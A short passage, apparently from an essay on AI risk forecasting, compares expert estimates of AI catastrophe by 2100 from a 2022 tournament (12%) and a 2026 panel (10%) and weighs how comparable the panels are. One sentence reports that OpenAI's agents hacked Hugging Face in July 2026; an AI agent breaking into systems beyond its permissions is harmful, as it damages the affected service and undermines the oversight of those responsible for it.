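Larger groups don't seem to have become much more worried either, at least by mid-2026. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of 12% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. In May and June 2026, a different panel of experts gave the same event a 10% chance, even if AI progress is rapid. One might have expected higher estimates, since AI had improved faster over those four years than almost anyone had predicted.

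The comparison is rough because the tournament's experts had closer ties to effective altruism. The newer panel may therefore have been less worried from the start, which could hide a real increase. The 2026 survey also came before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. That panel answers regular surveys, and asking its members the same question again would show whether the later incidents changed their estimates and whether the most and least worried members moved in the same direction.
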